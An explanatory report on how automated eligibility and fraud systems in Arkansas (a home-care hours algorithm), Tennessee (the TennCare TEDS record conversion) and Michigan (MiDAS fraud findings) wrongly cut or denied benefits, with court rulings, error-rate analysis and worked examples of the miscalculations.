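| The nurse records too little need | 10 | Clinically complex, 6–10 | 24 | Assessment error |
| The software misses her cerebral palsy | 11 | Reduced physical functions, 11–15 | 34 | Coding error |
| The state gives her group fewer hours | 11 | Clinically complex, 11–15 | 30 | Policy choice |

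A programmer could restore Ruth's hours after the coding error. If the state had lowered the hours for her group, only officials or legislators could restore them, and they would have to fund them. The diabetes problem falls between these cases. The software could match the version of the method it was built from but not the version Arkansas meant to use. A tester who checked the code against the wrong version would have found no error.

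The two known errors cannot account for all the cuts in Arkansas. The department's own review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients had lost hours, which is the source of the 4,000 figure. Even if those 4,000 included all of the roughly 1,600 people affected by the diabetes omission and as many as 999 affected by the cerebral palsy error, well over 1,000 people would have lost hours without either error. Undiscovered mistakes may explain some of those cuts, but the state's limits on hours are a likelier explanation for most.

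Those limits were tight for people with the greatest needs. The new system had a nominal maximum of 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. Two months later, only 158 people were in the group that received 46 hours. About 100 people had asked Legal Aid for help. Most had previously received at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. These people weren't typical, because those with large cuts had more reason to call a lawyer. The department said a substantial share of recipients had gained hours, but it didn't publish figures on how large the gains or losses were.

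Similar disputes continue in other states. Nearly 900 Nebraskans with developmental disabilities had their Medicaid funding cut after the state adopted an interRAI tool, according to an NBC News report summarized in KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Ohio and Indiana are also introducing the tool.

### The case for consistency

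Arkansas had a serious reason to limit nurses' discretion, because under the old process two people with the same needs could receive different hours if different nurses visited them. Officials argued that this invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal agency CMS approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. When Legal Aid later proposed returning to nurses' judgement, a CMS official wrote that the federal approval did not allow it, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

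Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of favouritism. The formula also left nurses with much influence, because they still had to choose between a score of three and a score of four. De Liban said people whose condition hadn't changed had received wildly different scores in successive assessments, while Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens.

Even if Fries is right, consistency is a reason to use a common scale. It doesn't justify any particular number of hours, because a formula can give everyone in the same condition too little care. Consistency also didn't require the state to impose large cuts all at once.

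### What the courts ordered

In July 2016 the federal judge, D. P. Marshall Jr., ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's hours before a final decision. He dismissed Ledgerwood's claims because Ledgerwood's circumstances at the time did not give him standing. Marshall also declined to block the assessment tool, according to his order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016).

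After the trial in the case, now called *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Marshall ruled for the state on Jacobs's claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules clear enough for people to know how it makes decisions. He ruled for Jacobs on notice, requiring the department's letters to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's benefits, refer specifically to the method and describe the relevant health conditions as precisely as practicable. The department changed its letters and went back to using the algorithm. Dobbs, whose hours had returned after the ruling, faced another cut.

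In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued in state court on a different ground. Arkansas law requires agencies to give public notice before they adopt a rule, and the plaintiffs argued that the state's notice did not mention the new way of setting hours. In the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Financial Impact Statement*, the rule's short title refers only to "ARChoices-New-15" and several related programme changes.

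Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours. The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The harms they described included going without food, remaining in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falls (Midpage 2017). The state argued that the harm was speculative and that it had substantially complied with the notice law. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld Griffen's order. The justices accepted that money could not repair such harm and found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their claim that the department had not complied with the notice law.

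Griffen issued his final ruling in May 2018 and barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. The department proposed an emergency rule, which a legislative council approved that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for this, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The federal and state rulings required the state to explain its cuts and consult the public properly, but they did not decide how many hours of care a person should receive, so a state could meet both requirements and still offer too little.

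### Optum's assessments

Arkansas replaced the algorithm in January 2019. Under the new process, a nurse from Optum, a health services company, visits each person and asks a standard set of questions. Software uses the answers to place the person in a tier, and the state then prepares a care plan. Optum's *Building Scalable Independent Assessments to Improve Arkansas Medicaid Outcomes* stresses that the state makes the final decision on care. The state wanted an outside assessor partly because care providers had been helping to decide which services people needed and had a financial reason to recommend more.

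The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018) reported that De Liban expected the new rules to raise the hours available to recipients from about five and a half a day to about six and a half. But the rules also capped annual spending per person. The cap was part of a wider plan to slow Medicaid spending, so it too was a policy choice.

The larger dispute was over who qualified at all. In 2019 the state denied services to 17% of 2,431 existing ARChoices clients and 33% of 1,207 new applicants, about 810 people in total, according to Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments*. Reviews later found that nearly 150 people who had been denied were eligible. An error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many cases the state reviewed, but those reversals are stronger evidence of wrongful decisions than the denial rates. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by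 lawyers who sued the state, puts the share of participants found ineligible at 30%, well above the state's 17% for existing clients.

Three recipients had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week before the state ended Ginger Elder's care and reduced the hours of Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore. All three appealed and asked to keep their care until a hearing, as federal rules allow, but they went without services for two to three months. The state conceded this and called it a mistake. In their lawsuit, the three recipients alleged that the state's computers cut benefits by the tenth day after a notice, whether or not someone had appealed, and that at least 30 other people had lost care in the same way.

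In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let the case go ahead, including claims against officials personally. The court saw no fundamental difference between Dearmore's complaint about her notice and the one Jacobs had won six years earlier. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each plaintiff, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The state also agreed to revise its notices, extend the appeal deadline from 30 days to 35, and automatically continue benefits for anyone who appeals in time unless they opt out.

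## Moving records into a new system at Tennessee's TennCare

Many of Tennessee's errors began with old records, unlike those in Arkansas, where the software misjudged people based on answers that nurses had just recorded. In 2019 Tennessee moved about 1.9 million people's records into a new eligibility system. Some records arrived with the wrong category, the wrong household or a missing entry, and the new software could end someone's coverage based on such a record before any caseworker had looked at it.

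### Seven years from procurement to launch

TennCare's previous eligibility system, Accent, was a decades-old mainframe that another department ran for it. *Declaration of Kimberly Hagan in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Class Certification* (Hagan, 2020) describes a process that depended almost entirely on paper. People could not apply online or by phone, and staff typed in their details. A second system, interChange, stored the eligibility records, but neither it nor Accent could make decisions automatically.

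The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health law, changed how states count income and households from January 2014. Accent could not be reprogrammed to follow the new rules, so Tennessee needed a new system. The state began the procurement in 2012, first hiring Northrop Grumman, a defence and technology company, and later replacing it with Deloitte. The new system was not ready in 2014, and the state relied on largely manual processes for another five years. Hagan gave the change of contractor as one reason for the delay but mainly blamed the complexity of Medicaid. The software had to test eligibility for every category, write the letters and exchange data with a long list of outside agencies.

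TennCare calls Deloitte's system the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, or TEDS. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, TEDS had a troubled start in March 2019 and launched statewide on 30 May. Both were stages of a changeover that took more than four months.

| Date in 2019 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 19 January | TennCare moves a group of records that includes Michael Hill's and Kerry Vaughn's |
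| 19 March | The lawsuit covers people who lost coverage from this date, and TennCare counts the system's renewals from it |
| 1 April | The system starts processing all applications, renewals and reported changes |
| 27 April | TennCare moves the records of DiJuana Davis's family |
| 30 May | The system is fully working statewide and can now handle appeals |

For two months, then, the system processed everyone's case before it could track appeals.

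### How TennCare tried to make the move safe

TennCare and Deloitte converted the data in waves, and waited until the first two had worked before moving most people's records. After each move, they ran a "benefits match", which compared a person's new category with the old one. If the new system would have selected someone for removal, TennCare put the case into "conversion status", which switched off the automated rules that could reduce coverage.

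When the last wave finished in May 2019, this freeze was protecting 342,200 people, equal to about 18% of everyone whose record had moved. Some of them probably no longer qualified, but launching without the freeze would have put all of them at risk at once.

The freeze only postponed the problem, because it ended when a person reported a change or came up for annual renewal. A mother who phoned to correct her address could bring her family back under the automated rules. In April 2020 the freeze still covered 138,358 people.

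People who had qualified through SSI, the federal cash aid, got less protection. TennCare compared their records with a file from the Social Security Administration. If the file showed that someone's SSI had stopped, TennCare lifted the freeze and the software checked whether they qualified under another category. Of the 6,628 people this happened to, TennCare had removed 2,773 from the programme by April 2020. Many may have been ineligible, and Hagan told the court that TennCare was rechecking all 6,628 with Social Security. But people who have lost SSI are the most likely to need the three special categories that the new system handled badly.

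### The missing indicators

All three categories are for people who used to receive SSI and now receive Social Security:

- Disabled adult children became disabled before the age of 22 and lost SSI because of a Social Security benefit, often one that began when a parent retired or died.
- Disabled widows and widowers, like Ruth, are between 50 and 65 and lost SSI because of a survivor's benefit.
- The "Pickle" group takes its name from a 1976 amendment. Its members would still qualify for SSI if the cost-of-living increases they have received since losing it did not count.

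Together these categories held 22,728 people in May 2020, less than 2% of TennCare's members.

The federal file contains indicators, which are codes that mark someone as a possible disabled adult child, widow or widower. TennCare did not load these indicators properly. The business rules for the categories existed, but a rule that requires an indicator will reject everyone whose indicator is missing. Workers were supposed to find the indicators in the raw federal data themselves, but did not do so consistently.

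The Pickle group has no federal indicator, so the software was meant to create a task for a worker to check whether someone belonged to the group. For several months after launch, the software did not consistently load the details that should have triggered this review. Until an update in July 2019, a worker could also decide the case without completing the task.

The court's opinion gives two dates for the end of the indicator problem. According to one passage, workers had to search the raw data until 2020, but according to two others, TennCare did not load the indicators properly until April 2023. Patrick Guyton's case suggests that the problem lasted at least until then. In May 2023 a worker looked for his indicator in the usual place, found nothing and concluded that he was in the wrong category. His mother, Donna, wrote on TennCare's form that he had once received SSI and now received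 Social Security. She also sent proof that he belonged to a disability programme that qualified him separately. TennCare sent a termination notice anyway. He kept his coverage because she appealed before it ended, and TennCare then admitted the mistake.

The system also failed to recognise some people who were still receiving SSI, which automatically qualifies a person for TennCare. Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, lost coverage for two months in 2019 and put off care her doctor had told her to get. In 2020 TennCare began asking Social Security to confirm that someone's SSI had stopped before acting on the file.

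### How one income passes one test and fails another

Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn were both disabled adult children, but the conversion put them in the Pickle category. This happened because the old database, InterChange, used a single code for all three special categories, so the conversion had to look up the exact one in Accent. When someone had several Social Security claim records, the conversion sometimes missed the right category and put the person in Pickle.

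Suppose Ruth has a younger brother, Sam, who lives in Tennessee and has been disabled since childhood. He received SSI until their father died. He then began to receive $1,150 a month in Social Security on his father's record, which ended his SSI. Cost-of-living increases have since added $150, so he now gets $1,300 and has no other income. The limit is $914 a month, the figure in Guyton's 2023 notice. Leaving aside small deductions, the software makes the same subtraction under both rules:

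counted income = monthly income − income the rule ignores

The Pickle rule excludes only the increases in Sam's Social Security benefit since his SSI stopped, so his counted income is $1,300 − $150 = $1,150, which is $236 over the limit. The rule for disabled adult children excludes the whole benefit, so his counted income is $1,300 − $1,300 = $0, and he qualifies.

Now take Joan, another disabled adult child whom the conversion has filed under Pickle. She gets $1,000 a month, including $120 in increases.

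| | Monthly benefit | Counted under Pickle | Counted as a disabled adult child | Effect of the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | $1,300 | $1,150 (over the limit) | $0 (qualifies) | Loses coverage |
| Joan | $1,000 | $880 (qualifies) | $0 (qualifies) | None for now |

The arithmetic is correct in every cell, so a tester who checked only the sums would find no fault. Sam might not find one either. He would read in his letter that the limit is $914 and that he earns too much, and if he checked his bank statement, he would see an income above $914.

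The timing made the error harder to catch. TennCare moved Hill's and Vaughn's records in January 2019, but Hill's termination notice did not go out until late May, when the conversion was almost finished. The mistake had no effect until the software next checked someone's income, so watching the first batches of records for immediate problems would not reveal it.

TennCare later reviewed everyone the conversion had placed in the Pickle category who had since lost full Medicaid. It found nine more people with the same problem and restored their coverage. That small number, in a conversion of this size, suggests that this fault was rare. The review did not include people like Joan, who were in the wrong category but still had coverage.

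### The Davis family

InterChange grouped people into cases that did not always match real households. The new system needed accurate households because the income limit depends on household size. The conversion rules therefore merged old cases by comparing case numbers, spouses and household members. They filled gaps with data from Accent and the federal insurance marketplace, which sometimes conflicted.

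The conversion wrongly split one family between two cases. It also placed the lead plaintiff, whom the court calls A.M.C., in a household headed by her grandmother, because it had used an outdated application.

DiJuana Davis and her children had the same interChange case number as another family. Their coverage ended in four steps:

1. On 27 April 2019 the conversion merged the two families into one case.
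2. The merged case kept the other family's address.
3. TennCare sent its requests for information to that address, so Davis never saw them.
4. When nobody replied, the system ended coverage for Davis and her five children on 26 August.

Davis found out three days later, when she rang the call centre. The worker wrongly told her that she could only reapply, when she could also appeal. She reapplied that day and appealed the following week, but TennCare told her that she would have no coverage while she waited. In October TennCare looked into her complaint about the address and found its error. It restored the family's coverage on 17 October, backdated to August. One son's record remained in a separate case until the following March.

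Backdated coverage pays old bills, but it could not make up for the surgery Davis had missed, which TennCare had already approved as medically necessary. By the time she had coverage again, she was pregnant and could not have the operation. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that she later had significant pregnancy complications that the surgery would have prevented.

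The court also found that TennCare had no way of knowing which other people it had put in the wrong household. TennCare relied on them to appeal or apply again, which was a poor way to find this error because they might not be getting their letters. Comparing each person's address in the old and new systems might have found some of them sooner. Pradhan and Liss also reported misdirected mail in their investigation of Deloitte-run systems.

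Hagan was right in 2020 that conversion errors such as merged households would not recur, because new cases start in the new system. But some faults were in the new software itself. When parents moved onto Transitional Medicaid, a temporary form of coverage, the system did not automatically give it to their children. A girl with spina bifida, Skai Anders, lost coverage for more than three months because of a computer error involving the same benefit. In another case, a hospital entered both a home address and a postal address for a newborn, and the software kept only the home address. His mother did not get the letter about his coverage and was left with a $2,647.95 balance at the paediatrician's office.

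### Who could see the errors and who could correct them

Hagan approved the design and Deloitte built it. CMS monitored the project and supplied guidance and checklists, and TennCare hired several other contractors to oversee parts of it as a check on one another. By May 2020 Deloitte had delivered nine major updates and many smaller changes.

A TennCare worker who suspected a system error could send the case to a quality control team, which would pass confirmed errors to Deloitte. This worked only if the worker recognised that something was wrong. A worker who looked at Sam's case would see a man in the Pickle category whose income was too high for it, which would not look like a system error.

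The call-centre workers who spoke to members had even less power, because none of them could decide a case. They worked for two contractors until July 2021, when Automated Health Systems took over all the calls. In July 2019 one worker confirmed by phone that the documents about Hill's status as a disabled adult child were in the system, but TennCare did not put him in the right category until April 2020.

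Stephen Smith, the director of TennCare, was the only defendant. The judge, Waverly Crenshaw, wrote that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers" and treated their mistakes as the agency's own, so TennCare was responsible to its members for them. The court did not have to decide whether Deloitte had built what TennCare asked for, because nobody had sued the company.

### The state's defence

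TennCare's best argument for the new system was how it compared with the old process, in which renewals depended on paper forms and on workers who typed in the data, analysed it and sent out notices by hand. The new system could approve some people overnight. By May 2020 it had completed more than two million renewals and other checks without asking the member to return a form. Members who had to reply received a partly completed form and could respond by phone, online or through an app.

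These gains are real, and Crenshaw accepted that the system worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. But the old process had accidentally protected some people. Hagan complained that members often stayed on the programme after the state received information suggesting they no longer qualified. A faster system removes those members sooner, but it also acts sooner on incorrect information.

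Smith also argued that the software checked every category before ending anyone's coverage. Its rules tested each one in order, and TennCare had members in all of them. He blamed wrong results on inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or some other defect. This may accurately describe the code, but Crenshaw rejected it as a defence because federal law protects people from losing coverage for which they qualify, and a test that lacks the necessary data does not protect them. He found that TennCare had known about the faults and had been slow to correct them. Because the faults shut disabled people out of categories meant for them, he ruled that the state had also violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

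In its post-trial brief, TennCare (2024) added that no plaintiff had standing to seek an injunction and that the court should break up the class. Smith argued that the named plaintiffs had their coverage back and were unlikely to lose it the same way again. Crenshaw accepted that TennCare had fixed some of the software errors, but he kept the case because the agency had not corrected the underlying problems in its notices and appeals.

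The opinion doesn't include a count of wrongful terminations. Members filed 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals between March 2019 and October 2022, and TennCare resolved 84% of them in the member's favour without a hearing. That share isn't the software's error rate, because some of those members may have sent in a missing document. The plaintiffs' stories are good evidence of how the system failed, but their lawyers chose them, so they are weak evidence of how often it failed.

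### Where the plaintiffs lost

Crenshaw had certified 15 questions for the whole class. The plaintiffs won at least part of nine, including those on the categories, the notices and access to hearings. They lost the other six:

- **Reasons for every category.** They did not show that a notice must explain why someone fails each of more than 40 categories. The opinion's summary lists this question among their wins, but its detailed reasoning rejects the claim.
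- **Disability accommodations.** The question was whether TennCare had any system for granting them. Crenshaw found that it did, "even if in name only", although he thought it needed an overhaul.
- **Help in person.** They identified nobody who had asked for it and failed to get it.
- **Hearings within 90 days.** CMS had temporarily waived the deadline.
- **Instructions for appealing.** They lost two questions about the wording of notices because they barely argued them.

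The plaintiffs also lost the testimony of their expert witness, Peter Blanck, who had concluded that TennCare's arrangements for disabled people were inadequate. Crenshaw excluded it because Blanck had relied on material that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. Blanck had not examined a random sample of cases or spoken to any members or officials.

The plaintiffs lost several of these claims because of problems with proof or drafting, so those losses do not mean the court approved of what TennCare did. The ruling establishes that the system was unreliable for people in the SSI-related categories, but not that TennCare failed disabled people in every way the plaintiffs alleged.

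### After the ruling

Crenshaw ruled on 26 August 2024 that the state had broken the law, but he did not decide on a remedy. The plaintiffs wanted the state to restore coverage to every class member still without it until TennCare could properly check each person's eligibility. They also wanted an order barring further terminations unless TennCare had first considered every eligibility category. They had not asked for damages. Crenshaw had postponed deciding whether the state could afford such an order.

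The judge sent the two sides to mediation over the scope of an injunction, according to Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the plaintiffs. In *Case Explainer*, a summary from another group on the plaintiffs' side, Grusin and Edwards (2024) expected the talks to cover the unlawful practices and the harm to members' health and finances.

Crenshaw had also closed the case administratively, which left it unclear whether the state's time to appeal had started. The state asked him to clarify, and the plaintiffs did not object. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed on 19 September that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal. The time to appeal will start only when the court enters a final judgment, either after successful mediation or, if mediation fails, after further proceedings.

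When the plaintiffs' lead lawyers updated the Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation* page after August 2025, they still described the case as ongoing and said that appeals might follow. The ruling did not penalize Deloitte or change its contract.

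## Deciding fraud without a caseworker in Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan used its unemployment system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud, fine them and take their tax refunds. From October 2013 to August 2015, it often did so without involving a caseworker. When officials later rechecked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, they reversed about 70% of them.

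Unemployment pay supports people who have lost a job through no fault of their own. Recipients in Michigan had to certify every two weeks that they still qualified and report any earnings. Employers also reported wages, but often only as a total for the quarter. MiDAS searched for differences between the two sets of records.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The steps appear in an opinion from a lawsuit over the system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020):

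1. MiDAS flagged a difference between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed. Staff could also open a case, for example after an employer complained that a former worker had quit.
2. The software sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. The person had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages, or 14 days on paper.
4. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the person had knowingly misled the state.
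5. The software sent two notices and a list of overpayments. The person had 30 days to appeal.
6. If they did not appeal, it sent a demand for the benefits, a penalty and interest.
7. If they did not pay, it claimed their federal and state tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Answering on time did not always help. The state's business rules were "logic trees", branching questions with a fixed result at the end of each branch. Some answers led to a finding of fraud even if the person also said the mistake was unintentional. The news site Bridge Michigan reported in 2020 that one risky answer was "I needed the money". Fraud depends on intent, but the program could not establish what a person had intended.

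People had ordinary reasons for not replying. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. Because she did not answer, it found a year later that she had committed fraud and billed her $34,475. The post office returned a notice to Michelle Davison as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address in December, but it never sent the questionnaire again.

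An unanswered form is not evidence of fraud, though the agency could argue that people had agreed to check their accounts and keep their addresses current. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Log-in records also showed activity on the accounts of Cahoo, Davison and two other plaintiffs around the time of the notices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022). This weakens their claim that they could not have known.

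The letters gave people little they could use to dispute the accusation. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had lied. In the other, which had the same title and form number, the agency accused them of misleading it.

### What a claim cost

Quarterly wage reports could create a mismatch where none existed. Suppose Dana had lived in Michigan in 2014, earned $3,000 a month in July and August, lost her job, and claimed $362 a week for four weeks in September. Her employer reported $6,000 for the quarter. The agency averaged income when it had no weekly figures, so it would have divided the $6,000 by 13 weeks and assigned her about $462 for each week, including the four when she claimed benefits.

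| | July and August (9 weeks) | September (4 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's real weekly pay | About $667 | $0 |
| Her weekly pay after averaging | $462 | $462 |
| Benefit she claimed each week | None | $362 |

Dana told the truth, but the averaged record makes it look as if she hid $462 in every week she claimed. If she didn't answer the questionnaire, she would owe the $1,448 she had received plus a penalty.

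At the time, the penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts under $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. Including repayment, someone overpaid by $499 owed $1,497, while someone overpaid by $500 owed $2,500. Dana's penalty would be $5,792, bringing her total bill to $7,240 before interest.

Khadija Cole received a real bill of this kind. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014. Cole cited the identical amounts as evidence of averaging. The agency demanded back everything it had paid her for those weeks:

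- Benefits: 13 × $362 = $4,706
- Penalty: 4 × $4,706 = $18,824
- Total: $23,530

The opinion gives the total as $24,530, but its figures add up to $23,530. Cole testified that she first learned of the debt from a letter around the summer of 2016, more than a year after the decision. She filed for bankruptcy that October and later signed a judgment admitting fraud. Her case therefore can't prove that averaging created the mismatch, although people in bankruptcy may settle for reasons other than guilt.

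### What the companies supplied and what the state chose

Michigan asked for bids in 2010, when it owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment costs. Auditors had said staff were too hesitant to accuse people, which might have cost the agency between $158 million and $278 million over three years. According to Bridge Michigan, the state's main aim was to cut operating costs.

FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, signed its contract in August 2011. It adapted its commercial product GenTax, configured almost all of MiDAS, and trained the agency's staff. The agency supplied the logic trees. FAST also agreed to develop templates for the letters and questionnaires, but witnesses disagreed about who wrote the text. Clayton Tierney, a state manager, testified that some FAST employees had helped draft it, while two other officials testified that no contractor had.

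SAS Institute supplied fraud-detection software. The same two officials said that its employees had no part in wording the forms either.

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, helped the state prepare its request for bids and then ran the office that kept the project on schedule and within budget. It also advised the agency on catching fraud, recommending that it average a person's earnings when the employer did not respond and the person gave no credible figures. CSG wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud and to offer fewer questionnaire answers that pointed to an innocent mistake.

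But CSG proposed that MiDAS only suggest a result, which an examiner would then review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which made agreeing easier, but a person would at least have looked at the file. CSG also wanted the questionnaire to state plainly that it concerned fraud and to say how much money was at stake. The agency left both out of its new form, and did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

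The agency wanted the software to automate as much of the adjudication process as possible, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals ruling from the Sixth Circuit. The state's 2013 budget cut more than 500 of the agency's staff. Federal rules still required a civil servant to gather the facts and decide eligibility.

The state also used MiDAS to search old claims. A state lawyer told a judge that the system had gone back six years, into the recession, when claims were unusually high, according to the Detroit Free Press' *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017). Searching old claims made the default rule far more dangerous, because people who had stopped claiming years earlier were likely to have moved or stopped checking their accounts.

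Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires in September 2012 and ignored two more in October, which he thought were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS. About four hours later the software closed his cases, and the agency issued four findings of fraud.

The state made most of the damaging choices. It set the rules, removed the examiner and extended the search. CSG's advice on averaging and on staff attitudes made matters worse, and FAST turned the rules into a working system. Employees of both companies worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and reported to Tierney, so they were well placed to notice the rules' effects.

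### From launch to the return of human review

The staff's reluctance to accuse people was an early warning, though CSG and the auditors treated it as a weakness. It was reasonable to hesitate over a doubtful case when the penalty could be up to four times the overpayment.

MiDAS began handling new claims in October 2013. In its first quarter of use, the state recovered $63 million in overpayments, up from $31 million the quarter before. Such a jump was a reason to check a sample of files by hand, though officials could also take it as success. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the launch, according to *Automated Stategraft*, a 2024 case study by Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused of fraud.

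Returned mail was a further sign. Starting in December 2014, several letters to another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, came back to the agency, but it kept collecting money from her.

The state's auditor general issued a critical report in June 2015, according to the federal court. In August, 22 months after the launch, the agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically and returned those decisions to staff. Kohl quotes the system's builder as saying that it had worked as the state intended, and that officials suggested turning it off only after newspapers had made it a big issue.

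In February 2016 the auditor's office found that only 8% of fraud findings had survived appeal, and in April it found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Turning off the automatic decisions did not cancel the debts they had created. The state took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds from May 2014 until July 2016, almost a year after the automatic decisions ended. She accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

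In January 2017 the state reassigned the agency's director and apologised. Governor Rick Snyder also signed a law that barred the agency from making fraud findings without human verification.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known figure comes from a review in late 2016, when the agency rechecked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that these cases were auto-adjudicated, so the 93% doesn't cover cases in which staff had taken part.

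The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but involved staff in some way. By May 2017 it had reviewed about half of them (14,454) and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of those reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The 47.5% error rate reflects the computer's decisions as well as human judgement. An employee opened both of Cole's cases, for example, but the computer moved each one from pending to closed within seconds. Even when staff made the finding themselves, they followed the same logic trees.

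In August 2017 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Review | Cases reviewed | How the agency had decided them | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 22,427 | By computer | 93% |
| By May 2017 | 14,454 | Flagged by computer, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
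| Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | By computer | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 44% |

The last two rows total 62,784 cases and cover everyone the agency had accused in the period who had not appealed. The agency reversed 43,928 of these cases, or 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases. The reversal rate for all the fraud findings was between 65% and 72%, depending on how many of those people won their appeals.

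That range covers only accusations of fraud. MiDAS also processed ordinary claims, and rechecking the people it accused can't show how often it wrongly denied benefits or how much fraud it missed.

A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency maintained that in most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. But in its May figures, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, and the agency reversed those cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures. Some of these people may have been overpaid and others, like Dana, would have been entitled to every dollar, but the agency lacked the evidence to call any of them frauds.

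The usual figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused by MiDAS is also approximate. In May 2017 the agency used that number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it upheld. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case, so the 43,928 reversals could plausibly involve somewhat fewer than 40,000 people.

### What it did to the people accused

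By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Only 13% of the reversals reported that May led to a refund. Many people got nothing back because the state had not yet collected anything from them, but they had still lived with the debt. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* lists foreclosures, repossessed vehicles, bankruptcies and failed credit checks among the consequences. A $20 million settlement in 2024 covered only about 3,000 people.

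Felicia Christian, an assistant teacher, received $2,500 in benefits in late 2014. The system generated a fraud accusation against her, and the agency told her she owed nearly $100,000. According to her lawyers, judges cleared her in a series of appeals in 2018 and 2019. When she lost another job during the pandemic, the state began taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a debt she thought she had settled, Bridge Michigan reported.

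Others missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated the findings against them as final and was garnishing some people's wages. By then, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment.

The state's penalty fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to about $160 million by December 2016. The following month, Snyder signed a bill that moved $10 million of it into the state budget. Officials did not know how much of the fund came from false accusations.

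### From FAST to Deloitte

Michigan kept renewing FAST's contract year by year after the scandal, including a $4.28 million extension in autumn 2019. During the pandemic it asked the company for more than 150 changes. Steve Gray, the agency's director at the time, had helped expose the false accusations as a lawyer for claimants, but even he conceded that the state could not replace FAST when the contract ran out in August 2020.

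Staff now had to approve every finding of fraud, but software could still hold up payments. In 2020 it flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims, leaving many people without money for weeks or months. For six weeks that spring, a developer's error had the opposite effect, letting first payments go out before the anti-fraud software had checked the claims, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). The agency blamed its slow response to such problems partly on its dependence on the contractor.

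Michigan signed a contract with Deloitte in April 2023 to replace MiDAS, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). FAST was among the losing bidders. Government Technology reported that the state expected to pay $78 million over ten years for the new system, compared with $52 million for MiDAS.

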